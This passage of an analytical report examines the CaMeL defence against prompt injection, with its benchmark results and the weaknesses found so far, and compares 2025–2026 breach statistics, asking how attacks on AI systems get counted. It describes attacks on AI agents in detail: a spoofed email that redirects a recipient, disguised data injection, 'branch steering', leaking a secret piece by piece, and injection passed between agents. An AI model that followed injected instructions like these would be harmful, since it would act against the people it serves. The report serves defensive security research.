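The first model, the planner, receives the user's request but no emails, documents or web pages. It turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The second model, the reader, extracts facts, such as a name or a date, from untrusted text but has no tools. The third part, the interpreter, is ordinary code that runs the planner's program line by line and stores each result without passing it to the planner.

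The interpreter also labels every value with its source and who may see it. A value derived from an untrusted email gets the email's label. Before the interpreter uses a tool, it checks the labels against a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a small Python function. Computer scientists have studied this way of tracking data since the 1970s.

### An email that changes the recipient

Suppose an employee of the shop tells an agent, "Send Bob the March price list. His address is in his latest email." The planner might write this program:

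```
email   = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = reader("Find Bob's address", email)
file    = get_file("March price list")
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An attacker posing as Bob has just sent an email that gives a false new address and asks the agent to forward the rest of the folder.

| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The interpreter fetches the attacker's email and labels it untrusted |
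| 2 | The email deceives the reader, which returns the attacker's address, and the interpreter labels the address untrusted too |
| 3 | The interpreter fetches the price list and labels it internal |
| 4 | The policy allows internal files to go only to known contacts, so the interpreter refuses to send the email |

The request for the rest of the folder fails earlier, because no line of the program forwards a folder and the reader cannot add such a line. The false address is more dangerous because the program needs an address. Willison's original design had no labels or policies, so it would have sent the price list to the attacker. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, pointed out this flaw, and Willison accepted the criticism.

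The interpreter would also block the action if Bob really had changed his address, but it could then prompt the employee to approve the new one. Instagram lacked a similar check, and Copilot had no such labels to stop EchoLeak.

A company can apply the same principle to people with a rule that no employee can reset a password alone. One help-desk agent takes the call, and a colleague who has not spoken to the caller must check and approve the request. A caller who deceives the first agent still does not get the password. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) calls CaMeL's division between two models a "separation of duty", the usual name for such rules in companies. The human version is weaker in one respect, because a persistent caller might also deceive the colleague, while the interpreter applies the same policy however convincing the email is.

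### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests an agent on 97 ordinary tasks that use simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tools. In the attacked runs, some of the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. The test measures how often attacks succeed and what share of the ordinary tasks the agent completes.

CaMeL's developers wrote in 2025 that their approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks succeeded in that evaluation. One did no harm because the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the test counted as obeying the instructions in them.

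*AgentSys* (2026) reran the 2025 CaMeL design with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without CaMeL, 30.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 63.5% of ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.0% of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) got almost the same result for CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of 97 tasks.

Part of the drop in completed tasks comes from planning before reading the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment, with all of CaMeL's policies switched off. The share of tasks completed still fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so models that plan better seem to lose less.

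The policies can also reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed 67% without policies and 37.5% with them. The size of the drop is uncertain because they ran only 16 tasks, three times each. But a weaker model also completed 37.5% with policies. A better planner cannot complete a task if the policy blocks a step that the task needs.

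*ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, partly because the planner has to write a whole program.

Several systems from 2026 try to keep the agent more useful. SecureClaw lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. *Kairos* enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the outside world, with help from a second model. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose planner can approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance.

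| System | Part of AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rerun by *SecureClaw* | All | 0% | 29.9% |
| *SecureClaw* | All | 0.64% | 60.8% |
| *Kairos*, with one of three agents | All | 2.7% (47.0% undefended) | 85.1% (82.7% undefended) |
| Randori, with GPT-5.2 | Banking | 0.5% | 75% |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because the others used different models or tasks. The developers of each new system also tested it themselves. Still, the newer systems fairly consistently complete many more tasks than CaMeL did in the reruns, and each lets a few attacks through.

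### Wrong actions that the rules permit

CaMeL prevents an attacker from adding steps to the program, but an attacker can still supply false information for an existing step. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it, and the attacker has replaced the bill with a different payment request. The program reads the file and makes a payment, as the user asked. This was the other attack that succeeded in the 2025 evaluation, and CaMeL's developers replied that it was outside the threats they had designed for. Both of Randori's failures were of the same kind. A policy could forbid payments based on file contents, but it would also stop the agent from paying genuine bills this way.

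Attackers can also disguise false information as trustworthy data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, wrote emails whose text imitated the format in which an agent receives its mail. A model may treat one such email as two, the second from a trusted colleague. The punctuation doesn't have to be exact, because a model doesn't read data by strict rules the way a conventional program does.

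Against GPT-5.2 without extra defences, 49.1% of these attacks succeeded. CaMeL without policies reduced this only to 25.0%, because the reader still extracted the false values. Adding its normal policies should have stopped many of the remaining attacks, but the rate fell only to 23.1%. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL lost the labels when the reader extracted a value, and reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. CaMeL's strict setting stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

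Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in the labelling. Suppose a program starts with "rich = true" and changes it to "false" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and the interpreter leaves "rich" without a secret label even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the CaMeL paper, accept that their extended version has the same gap and call fixing it important future work. Garby and colleagues also showed that a program could leak a secret piece by piece if CaMeL kept retrying the program after the policy blocked it. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that their version does not retry.

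These are mistakes in ordinary code, so programmers can find and correct them. Writing the right policies is harder. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about leaving them to users. For example, if a policy trusted every address in old emails, an attacker could gain that trust by sending one email.

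The CaMeL paper also warns of fatigue among users who have to approve too many actions. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing if the request is misleading. Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with a comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer. All three asked the user before running the attacker's command, but presented it as the maintainer's recommendation. An approval request is more useful if ordinary code writes it. CaMeL's interpreter, for instance, could show the employee the new address and its source, an outside email.

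*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that the design assumes the user's request is trustworthy. If an employee pastes an attacker's text into the request, the planner will treat it as an instruction.

### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

A planner that never sees the data cannot react to it. When an online shop's checkout page says "please log in first", an ordinary agent reads the message and logs in, but a CaMeL agent can log in only if its program already includes that step.

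Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require it, and CaMeL's usefulness dropped severely on them. AgentDojo may therefore make the design look more practical than it is, although the reruns already show a major drawback.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the CaMeL paper, proposes a solution in which the planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee. The agents in this study operated a computer by looking at its screen, which required much longer programs. These averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

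The study's claim that this approach keeps up to 57% of an agent's performance is based on 109 tasks that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. With the defence, the agent solved 57% of them when it had five attempts at each, but only 28% on the first attempt. The 28% figure is a better guide to tasks like making a purchase, which an agent cannot safely try five times.

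Attackers can also exploit the branches in an agent's program. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it because its program included a step for closing such notices. In this attack, which the researchers call "branch steering", the attacker causes the agent to follow an existing step in the wrong place without adding a new one. The researchers' additional checks did not reliably stop it.

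### Trained resistance and design limits

Training can make successful attacks on a model rare. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and attacked each model 949 times. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They caution that the zero may reflect the attacks used in the test, since participants in a large public competition had successfully attacked every leading model it included.

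The results for GPT-5.2 support this caution. AgentDojo's existing injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time without extra defences, whereas the disguised data from Choi and colleagues succeeded 49.1% of the time. Training had made the model resistant to instructions in the data, but it still treated false data as true.

A design limit can block an attack however it is worded. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attacker needed an action that a program for the user's task would not normally contain, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of recent transactions. Rewording the attacker's email would not add a payment to that program. In the other 47, the program might already contain the action, so protection depended on the policies.

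Even the first kind of protection depends on the planner writing a sensible program. In one task, the user asked the system to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could carry out any instructions it found, which gave the attacker back the power the design was meant to remove. Some attacks on this task succeeded when policies were switched off.

Connecting several protected agents can also undo the separation. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that one agent may copy untrusted text into its request to another, whose planner then treats the text as the user's instruction. Across five models, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The rate fell to zero when the interpreter also kept untrusted data out of requests between agents.

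*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for limits outside the model, and the evidence supports this, at least where a written rule can forbid the harmful action. But a rule about permitted recipients cannot be used to check whether an email's claim of a late delivery is true, so an agent that summarises the email still relies on the model's judgement. Design limits and training therefore work best together, with limits on the actions that could do the most damage and training to reduce the remaining errors.

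### What products relied on in 2026

Deployed products relied mainly on training models to resist prompt injection, filters and user approval, with written limits on particular actions. In 2025, Google described a layered defence for its Gemini assistant that included training the model on attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI and Anthropic report in their system cards how well their models resist injection.

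Some products had narrower limits in ordinary code. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added code to Copilot that removes links. According to Choi and colleagues, OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, gives the buttons and links on a page random labels, so an attacker cannot easily create a fake button with the same label as a real one.

Tracking where every value came from was much less common, if any large product did it at all. In July 2026, after successful attacks on six products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nanobrowser, Choi and colleagues concluded that current agents do not keep trusted and untrusted data apart. A likely reason is that this tracking makes an agent less useful. A company selling a general assistant would lose customers if the assistant completed half as many tasks. An agent that does the same few things every time, such as the shop's email router, should lose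 less usefulness, because a programmer can write its plan once and test it before any customer's email arrives.

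## Where recorded breaches began in 2025 and 2026

In two large sets of breach data for 2025, attackers got in most often by exploiting a software flaw. In a much smaller set from early 2026, phishing was the most common way in. These rankings don't show how often attackers got in through an AI system, because their categories describe conventional software and human victims. More than a fifth of the breached organisations IBM surveyed reported an attack on AI, but many of those attacks may not have involved deceiving a model.

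### Four sources and their samples

Verizon collects breach records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, and adds its own investigations and publicly reported cases. It counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. The 2026 edition of its report covers 22,624 breaches, more than any earlier edition.

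*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reports every quarter on the cases its response team handled. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out a yearly survey of organisations that have had a breach, which IBM (2026) publishes.

| Source | Who is counted | Period | Denominator | Main figures |
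|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Victims known to its contributors, to Verizon or to the public | November 2024 to October 2025 | 19,905 breaches, leaving out employees' errors and misuse | Exploited flaws 31%, phishing 16%, stolen credentials 13%, pretexting 6% |
| Kutscher | Organisations that Mandiant investigated | 2025 | Mandiant's intrusion cases | Exploited flaws 32%, voice phishing 11%, earlier compromise 10%, email phishing 6% |
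| Cisco Talos | Organisations its response team helped | January to March 2026 | Cases with a known way in, probably about 17 | Phishing over a third, valid accounts 24%, exploited flaws 18% |
| IBM | 602 organisations that had a breach | March 2025 to February 2026 | Organisations | Over 20% had a breach targeting AI models or applications |

Verizon's documents give two different periods for the data. The dataset description and Verizon's website give 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, while the introduction and Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) give "Oct 2024 through Nov 2025". Press coverage is also split. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the shorter period, and TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* gives the longer one. The shorter period is almost certainly correct, because Verizon gives exact days for it and says that it uses the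 same ones every year. Both periods cover the months of the Drift theft and the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, but not the Cline and Instagram attacks of 2026.

### Why the rankings differ

The Talos ranking rests on very few cases. Its percentages for valid accounts and exploited flaws fit 4 and 3 cases out of 17, and "over a third" for phishing would then mean 6. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 17% to 59% for phishing and from 6% to 41% for exploited flaws. Phishing may well have been the most common way in among all the attacks of that quarter, but 17 cases are too few to establish it.

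The usual margin of error for Verizon's 31%, 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is about 0.6 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether its 19,905 breaches resemble breaches in general, which a bigger sample would not resolve.

A single set of flaws can also change the ranking for months. In the second half of 2025, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, known as ToolShell, against many organisations. According to Cisco Talos, attacks on public-facing applications such as SharePoint peaked at 62% of its cases, then fell to 18% by the first quarter of 2026 as customers installed the patches. The difference in dates may explain much of the disagreement between the sources, since the two annual sources include the ToolShell months and Talos's latest quarter came after them.

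The mix of victims also affects how entry routes rank. In Verizon's breakdowns, exploited flaws account for 42% of initial access in retail but only 20% in healthcare. In finance they account for 22%, almost level with phishing at 20%. By region, their share ranges from 30% in Northern America to 47% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A security firm that mostly serves American banks could therefore publish a very different ranking from one that mostly serves European retailers, even if both investigated every case perfectly.

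This may be why a change that is new in one source is years old in another. Verizon's report ranked exploited flaws as the top starting point for breaches for the first time in 19 editions, while Kutscher reports that they have led Mandiant's cases for six years in a row.

### Breaches with no known beginning

The denominator in Verizon's chart of "known initial access vectors" is about 20,000 breaches. Almost exactly that many remain after subtracting about 2,600 employee errors, lost devices and cases of misused access from the total of 22,624. Either investigators found the way in for nearly every remaining breach, or the percentages include breaches where they did not, despite the chart's label.

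The second explanation is more likely. The four published categories add up to only 66%. Verizon says it often lacks details of an incident, and that it collected more data in bulk this year from extortion campaigns and ransomware gang activity. A gang that publicizes a victim has little reason to explain how it got in. If all the remaining 34% were unknown, exploited flaws would account for 47% of the breaches whose starting point is known (31 ÷ 66). Phishing would rise in proportion, so the ranking would stay the same.

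Some ways in are probably harder to trace than others, which could change the order. Kutscher describes spies who hide in routers and other network devices, in some cases for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so the evidence of the first entry is gone by the time they discover such an intruder. These devices are a common target for exploits, which suggests exploited flaws are undercounted in spying cases. Deception can also leave little trace if it happened on an employee's own phone or if a criminal stole the password long before using it.

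Mandiant's category of earlier compromise also obscures how a breach began. It covers cases where one group broke in and passed the access to another, and it was the most common way in for ransomware, at 30%. The first group may have used a malicious advertisement or persuaded someone to paste a command into their computer. The label "earlier compromise" correctly describes how the second group got in, but it doesn't show how often deception works.

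A legal duty to report breaches would give a less selective sample. Since May 2025, Australia has required larger businesses to tell the government within 72 hours if they pay a ransom, as its Department of Home Affairs explains in a contribution to Verizon's report. But the duty applies only to businesses that pay, and 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay.

### Phishing, pretexting and the trend

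The sources also use different names for the same kind of deception. Verizon defines phishing as sending a message and waiting for the victim to act on it, and pretexting as conversing with the victim by telephone, text or email. Verizon therefore counts voice phishing as pretexting, whereas Mandiant gives it a separate category. The call to Clorox's help desk would be pretexting under Verizon's definition, even though the caller claimed little more than a forgotten password.

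Mandiant's two phishing categories add up to 17%, and Verizon's phishing and pretexting add up to 22%. The totals are fairly close, but only in Mandiant's data does most of the deception happen by telephone. Kutscher thinks better email filters have pushed attackers towards the telephone. Mandiant's clients may also have better filters than the average victim in Verizon's data, though neither source gives figures that would settle this.

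Verizon added pretexting to its chart of initial access vectors in the 2026 edition. Stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13% in the same edition, partly because Verizon could now count some of those cases as pretexting, such as when a caller talks a help desk into resetting a password and then logs in with it. Verizon calculates that stolen credentials would have stood at 16% without the new category, so the change accounts for three points of the nine-point fall.

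| Way in | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | 2026 edition without the pretexting category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 20% | 31% | Not published |
| Stolen credentials | 22% | 13% | 16% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% | Not published |
| Pretexting | Not in the chart | 6% | None |

Exploited flaws would still have come first by far. Pretexting was about as common as the year before, within the margin of error. Verizon added it to the chart because several prominent ransomware attacks had started that way, so its appearance there is not evidence of growth.

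The share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell, but the number Verizon recorded rose. The previous chart covered 9,891 breaches, about half as many as the new one, according to Verizon's *2025 DBIR Executive Summary* (2025). Stolen credentials accounted for 22% of the old total and 13% of the new one, or roughly 2,200 and 2,600 breaches. Breaches that began with exploited flaws grew much faster, from about 2,000 to 6,200. Some of that growth must come from the new contributors and the bulk collection, but Verizon does not say how much.

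Independent evidence indicates that the problem itself got worse. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and Verizon tracked how quickly more than 13,000 organisations fixed them. The organisations completely fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The median organisation also had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. Help Net Security notes that the data predates the surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws, which might otherwise seem the obvious explanation for the rise. TechTarget expects later editions of Verizon's report to show even more exploited flaws because of that surge.

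### Whether deception still comes first

Adding some of Verizon's figures together can reverse the ranking. Optery's *Social Engineering Looms Large* (2026) adds phishing (16%), pretexting (6%) and stolen credentials (13%) to get 35%, more than the 31% for exploited flaws. It argues that criminals usually obtain credentials by deceiving someone, often long before the breach that investigators examine. Optery benefits if readers agree, because it sells a service that removes personal details from the internet so that attackers cannot use them in deceptive messages.

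The sum is legitimate, because Verizon tries to record one first action for each breach and the categories should overlap little. The weak point is the assumption about credentials. If d is the share of stolen-credential cases that began with deception, deception comes first only when

16 + 6 + 13d > 31

which requires d to be above 9/13, or about 69%. Nobody has measured d. Verizon says that how attackers obtained credentials is often unknown, and lists phishing, password-stealing malware and data from earlier breaches as possible sources. Some credentials clearly involve no deception. In one of Cisco Talos's cases from early 2026, the victim had accidentally published a GitHub access token on a public website, and the attacker used it to search thousands of repositories for more secrets. The Drift tokens came from an intrusion into a supplier, and no one has reported that its customers'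 staff were deceived.

Optery calls 35% an upper bound on the share of breaches that began with deception, but the true share could be higher. A third of breaches fall outside the four categories, and some of these may have begun with baiting, Verizon's separate label for malicious downloads that people find through adverts or search results. Exploited flaws appear to be the largest single category, but deception as a whole may or may not be larger.

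Verizon's best-known figure, that 62% of breaches involved a "human element", counts unintentional human involvement at any stage of a breach, including mistakes with no attacker, so it cannot show where breaches began. If a hospital clerk sends a patient's records to the wrong address, the breach counts towards the 62% but does not appear in the chart of how attackers got in. DomainTools, a security company, reproduces the components from the 2025 edition, which were credential abuse (32%), social engineering and similar actions (23%), errors (14%) and people running malware (7%). These add up to 76%, more than that year's total of about 60%, because one breach can involve several of them.

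A breach can also belong to both the 31% and the 62%. An attacker might exploit a flaw in remote-access software, find an employee's password inside and use it to open the mail server. That breach began with a software flaw and later involved credential abuse, which is a common sequence. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of the breaches in its chart, three times as many as began with it. A company could reasonably use the 31% to decide how to keep attackers out and the 39% to decide how to limit what they can do once they are in.

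### Breaches through other companies

Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 edition, up from 30% in the 2025 edition and 15% in the 2024 edition. This category is much broader than thefts like the one from Drift. It includes breaches where attackers exploited a flaw in a supplier's product, broke into a supplier that held the victim's data, or used a supplier's connection to reach the victim's systems.

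Most exploited flaws are in products the victim bought from someone else, so breaches that exploit them also count as third-party breaches. The rise in exploited flaws (11 percentage points) could account for more than half of the rise in third-party breaches (18 points), though the two figures have slightly different denominators. Verizon does not publish the share of each type of third-party breach, so it is impossible to tell from the 48% how much more often attackers are stealing tokens from suppliers.

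Verizon uses Drift as an example of a breach that fits more than one type. The intruder took the tokens from one supplier, Salesloft, and used them to copy data that customers kept with another, Salesforce. Verizon concludes that many of the well-known cloud breaches of 2025 resulted from missing two-factor authentication, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. In one partner's data on suppliers' cloud accounts, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions were still there after almost eight months.

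Verizon advises paying special attention to accounts that belong to programs instead of people, because it expects attackers to use them as companies adopt AI agents. The Vercel breach, in which an employee had given an AI product "Allow All" access to a work account, suggests attackers had already begun doing so by spring 2026.

### How many breaches involved an attack on AI

More than 20% of the 602 organisations in IBM's survey reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services that ran AI (27%). An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.

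The figure covers only organisations that had already had a breach, so it doesn't measure how often the average company's AI comes under attack. It also isn't a share of all breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covered breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records, and in at least the previous edition the researchers chose organisations whose breaches were neither very small nor very large. The 2025 report relied on interviews with 3,470 managers at 600 organisations. These managers know a lot about their breaches, but they may not agree on what counts as an "AI application".

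The Drift theft shows how much that definition can affect the survey result. It happened during IBM's survey period and may have affected more than 700 organisations. A manager at any of them could truthfully report a breach through a compromised AI chat product, although the thief never needed the chatbot. A few such thefts from popular AI suppliers could account for much of the 20%, even if nobody deceived a model.

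IBM's list of causes supports this interpretation. The two leading causes are both faults in the conventional software around a model, and they account for 54% of the AI breaches if each organisation named only one cause. All other causes, including prompt injection and poisoned training data, would then account for the remaining 46% of the breaches, which affected a little over 9% of the organisations surveyed. This estimate is rough, because managers may have named several causes and a prompt injection could have led to a compromised plug-in. But it agrees with the sample of security advisories that Shifat and colleagues examined, where about seven in ten flaws in software built around language models were ordinary ones.

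IBM's announcement opens with a different figure: one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled". This was 56% more than the year before, so the earlier share was about 16%. IBM says most of these attacks used deepfake impersonation or malware made with AI. The attackers were using AI rather than targeting it, so this figure should not be added to the 20% or quoted in its place.

Mandiant's position may conflict with IBM's less than it seems to. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not see 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. The statement ends a passage mostly about criminals using AI, for instance in malware that queries a language model for help while it runs. It is good evidence that attackers' use of AI had not transformed how they broke in, but weaker evidence about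 attacks on companies' own models, which Kutscher does not count separately.

One of Mandiant's examples shows why a single figure for "AI breaches" would be hard to interpret. A password-stealing program called QUIETVAULT checked infected computers for AI command-line tools and gave any it found ready-made prompts to search for configuration files. The attacker already had access by then, so the victim's AI tool should be included in a record of everything that happened in the breach, but not in a record of how the breach began.

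IBM and Mandiant can both be right, since a breach may target an AI application without being caused by anything the AI did. Neither source gives the share of breaches in which an attacker got in by deceiving a model. The exact share is unknown, but the available evidence suggests that it was small in 2025. Most of the causes IBM lists are conventional, Mandiant's investigators did not single out such cases, and researchers rather than criminals carried out the best-documented attacks on assistants that year.

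Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 users whom Anthropic had sanctioned for misusing its models in cyberattacks. Phishing accounted for 44% of the initial access methods these users sought help with, yet its share of breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing of organisations more successful.

Verizon also measured "shadow AI", meaning AI services that employees use without permission. It found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users did so through non-company accounts. At the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI browser extensions, many of which collect the contents of the pages a person visits. These accounts and extensions enlarge the attack surface because each is another place from which an attacker could get company data, but the figures do not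 show that anyone attacked them.

### Drift, Cline and Instagram in Verizon's scheme

Verizon classifies incidents with a published scheme called VERIS, which records who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and what harm resulted. Actions fall into seven groups, including hacking, malware, error and "social", which covers phishing and pretexting. Social actions exploit people, and VERIS calls the matching asset Person. Verizon's definition of that asset includes the joke "No AI chatbots allowed", but the exclusion affects how incidents are classified.

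An attacker who deceives a model therefore cannot be recorded as having used social engineering. The nearest group is hacking, which means bypassing a system's logical security, and the nearest asset is a server. Verizon has classified only one of the three incidents below, Drift. Cline and Instagram should be covered in its 2027 edition, so their entries here are estimates based on its definitions.

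| Incident | Likely entry | What the entry would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Stolen credentials, through a third party | That the supplier sold an AI product |
| Cline, January and February 2026 | Exploited flaw or stolen credentials | The agent that probably followed the issue title |
| Instagram, April and May 2026 | Exploited flaw or another kind of hacking | The conversation with a support model |

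Verizon describes Drift as a Salesforce plug-in and never mentions AI in its account of the theft. In this case the omission does no harm, because the theft did not depend on AI and the term "stolen credentials" is enough for a defender to know what to fix.

The Cline entry would depend on how far back the investigator looked, because Verizon records the first action it can determine. An investigator who accepted Bargury's reconstruction would start with the issue title and might record an exploited flaw in the build pipeline, while one who had only Cline's own account would start with the publishing token and record stolen credentials. Neither entry would show that an agent with shell access had read a stranger's text.

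Most of the people affected by the attack on Cline would not appear in breach figures. The tampered version put unwanted software on users' computers, but nobody has confirmed that it took their data. Under Verizon's definitions, that makes it an incident rather than a breach, regardless of how many of the roughly 4,000 downloads led to an installation. The theft of Cline's token could still count as one breach, since credentials are a type of data.

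The Instagram case shows the gap most clearly. If the attackers had telephoned a human support agent, claimed to own an account and asked for a reset link at a new address, Verizon would have recorded pretexting. Because they typed the same request to a model, Verizon would have to record something else. If Meta is right that the model worked properly and separate code failed to compare two addresses, "exploited flaw" describes the breach well. If the model's judgement was at fault, defenders who relied on that label would look for a patch when they needed to remove one of the model's permissions.

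An attack like EchoLeak could be misrecorded as phishing. An investigator who found the malicious message in an employee's inbox would be likely to choose that category, even though the employee had never opened the message. The company might then give staff more training instead of changing the AI assistant.

Counting breaches by affected organisation also distorts the picture. The Drift intrusion could produce hundreds of entries, one for each customer that lost data. If all 700 potentially affected organisations were in Verizon's chart, they would make up more than a quarter of the breaches that began with stolen credentials. The Instagram attackers may have entered 20,225 accounts, but the campaign would probably be a single entry because all the accounts belonged to users of one company.

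None of this shows that attacks on models are common. Cline and Instagram together might add two entries to a chart of about 20,000. But even if there had been 200 similar cases, or 1% of the total, readers could not have identified them from the published categories.

Investigators could close much of the gap by recording whether each attack would still have worked if ordinary code had replaced the model. The Drift attack would have, but the Cline attack almost certainly would not. For Instagram, it depends on whether Meta's explanation is correct, which an investigator with access to the code and chat logs could determine.
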